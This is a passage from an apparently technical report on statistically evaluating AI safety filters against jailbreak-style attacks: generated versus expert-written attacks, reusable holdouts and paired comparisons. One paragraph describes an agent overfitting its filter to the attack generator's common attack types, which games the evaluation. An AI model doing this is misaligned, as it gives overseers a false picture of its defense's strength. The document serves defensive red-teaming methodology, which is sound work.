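An evaluator can restore some of the assumptions by treating each attack family as one test item. Qian and colleagues, for example, ran 330 combinations of model, data set, held-out method and random seed, but calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole attack methods. The interval for Persist-3's 45.8% detection rate runs from 33.5% to 62.7%, which is wide because there were only eleven methods.

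For a filter fixed in advance, 100 attack families would give a margin of 13.6 points, but it would be hard to find that many that really differ. Evaluators also don't draw families at random from a complete list, and no current list includes future families. The calculation therefore applies only to families like those the evaluator happened to collect.

Treating attack writers as the units may be more realistic, because an evaluator can choose people at random from a defined pool. If 500 writers work separately and each contributes one attack, the margin for a fixed filter is 6.1 points. The result applies to writers from that pool with the same time and information. If the writers share ideas, their attacks are not independent. The pool may also not include anyone as skilled as the most dangerous attacker.

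A fixed generator comes closest to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Jones and colleagues used a prompt asking for queries about a dangerous substance, and independently sampled 100,000 queries from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing. Even if many of the queries are alike, they are independent draws from one source, so the ordinary margins apply. However, the population score describes only that generator. If the generator almost always writes role-play attacks, the score will mostly measure resistance to role-play, however precise it is.

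The generator has to stay the same throughout the search. An automated attacker that learns from each failed attempt is a better test of security, but its attacks depend on one another and on the filter, so they are not the independent sample that the theorems require.

### Reusing old attacks or writing new ones

An evaluator who has a generator has much less reason to reuse a holdout. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes a fresh sample for every analysis as the ideal. Splitting existing data into fresh pieces is a poor substitute, because the evaluator has to know the number of analyses in advance and each piece is small, problems that a generator avoids.

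Testing 50 submissions on 500 fresh attacks each would take 25,000 attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 1.9 million queries for 19 substances, enough to test 3,800 submissions at that rate. Thresholdout's theorem requires 1.4 million prompts to answer 100 queries. An evaluator who could produce that many could instead give each of 100 submissions 14,000 new prompts.

Fresh attacks make it harder to compare submissions. If two filters are each 93% accurate and the evaluator tests them on different sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the evaluator tests both on the same 1,000 prompts and their verdicts differ on 40, the standard error is 0.6 points. Miller recommends such paired comparisons. The evaluator can make them with fresh attacks by running both the new filter and the previous best on each fresh set, which doubles the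 number of filter runs but requires no extra attacks.

The agent can still adapt to the generator. It can learn from its scores on fresh attacks which kinds the generator produces most often, and it may build a filter that stops those and little else. This would not be overfitting in the statistical sense, because the filter would do just as well on new attacks from the same generator. An evaluator would need attacks from another source to notice the problem.

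Reuse makes more sense for attacks that are hard to replace, such as those written by biology specialists or the best entrants in a red-teaming contest. Reusing a suite also lets the evaluator compare new defenses with earlier ones. But a suite of expert attacks is likely to be small and to contain several attacks from each writer, and the reusable-holdout guarantees are weakest for small, correlated samples. The methods therefore work best on large generated suites, where the evaluator could generate fresh attacks anyway. These conclusions are inferred from the theorems, since none of these studies tested a reusable holdout made of attacks.

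In practice, the evaluator could use generated attacks during development and save the expensive ones for the end. The agent could receive scores on fresh attacks, or one-bit feedback if the evaluator has to reuse attacks. REUSE could check whether individual changes are real improvements. After the defense is frozen, people and automated attackers would study it and write new attacks, and the evaluator would run the expert suite once.

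The development scores would then have a statistical guarantee for the generator's attacks. The final attacks would show whether particular attackers could break the defense with a given budget, but no theorem would extend that result to stronger attackers. If the agent then revises the defense, the evaluator has to find new experts or accept a weaker test.
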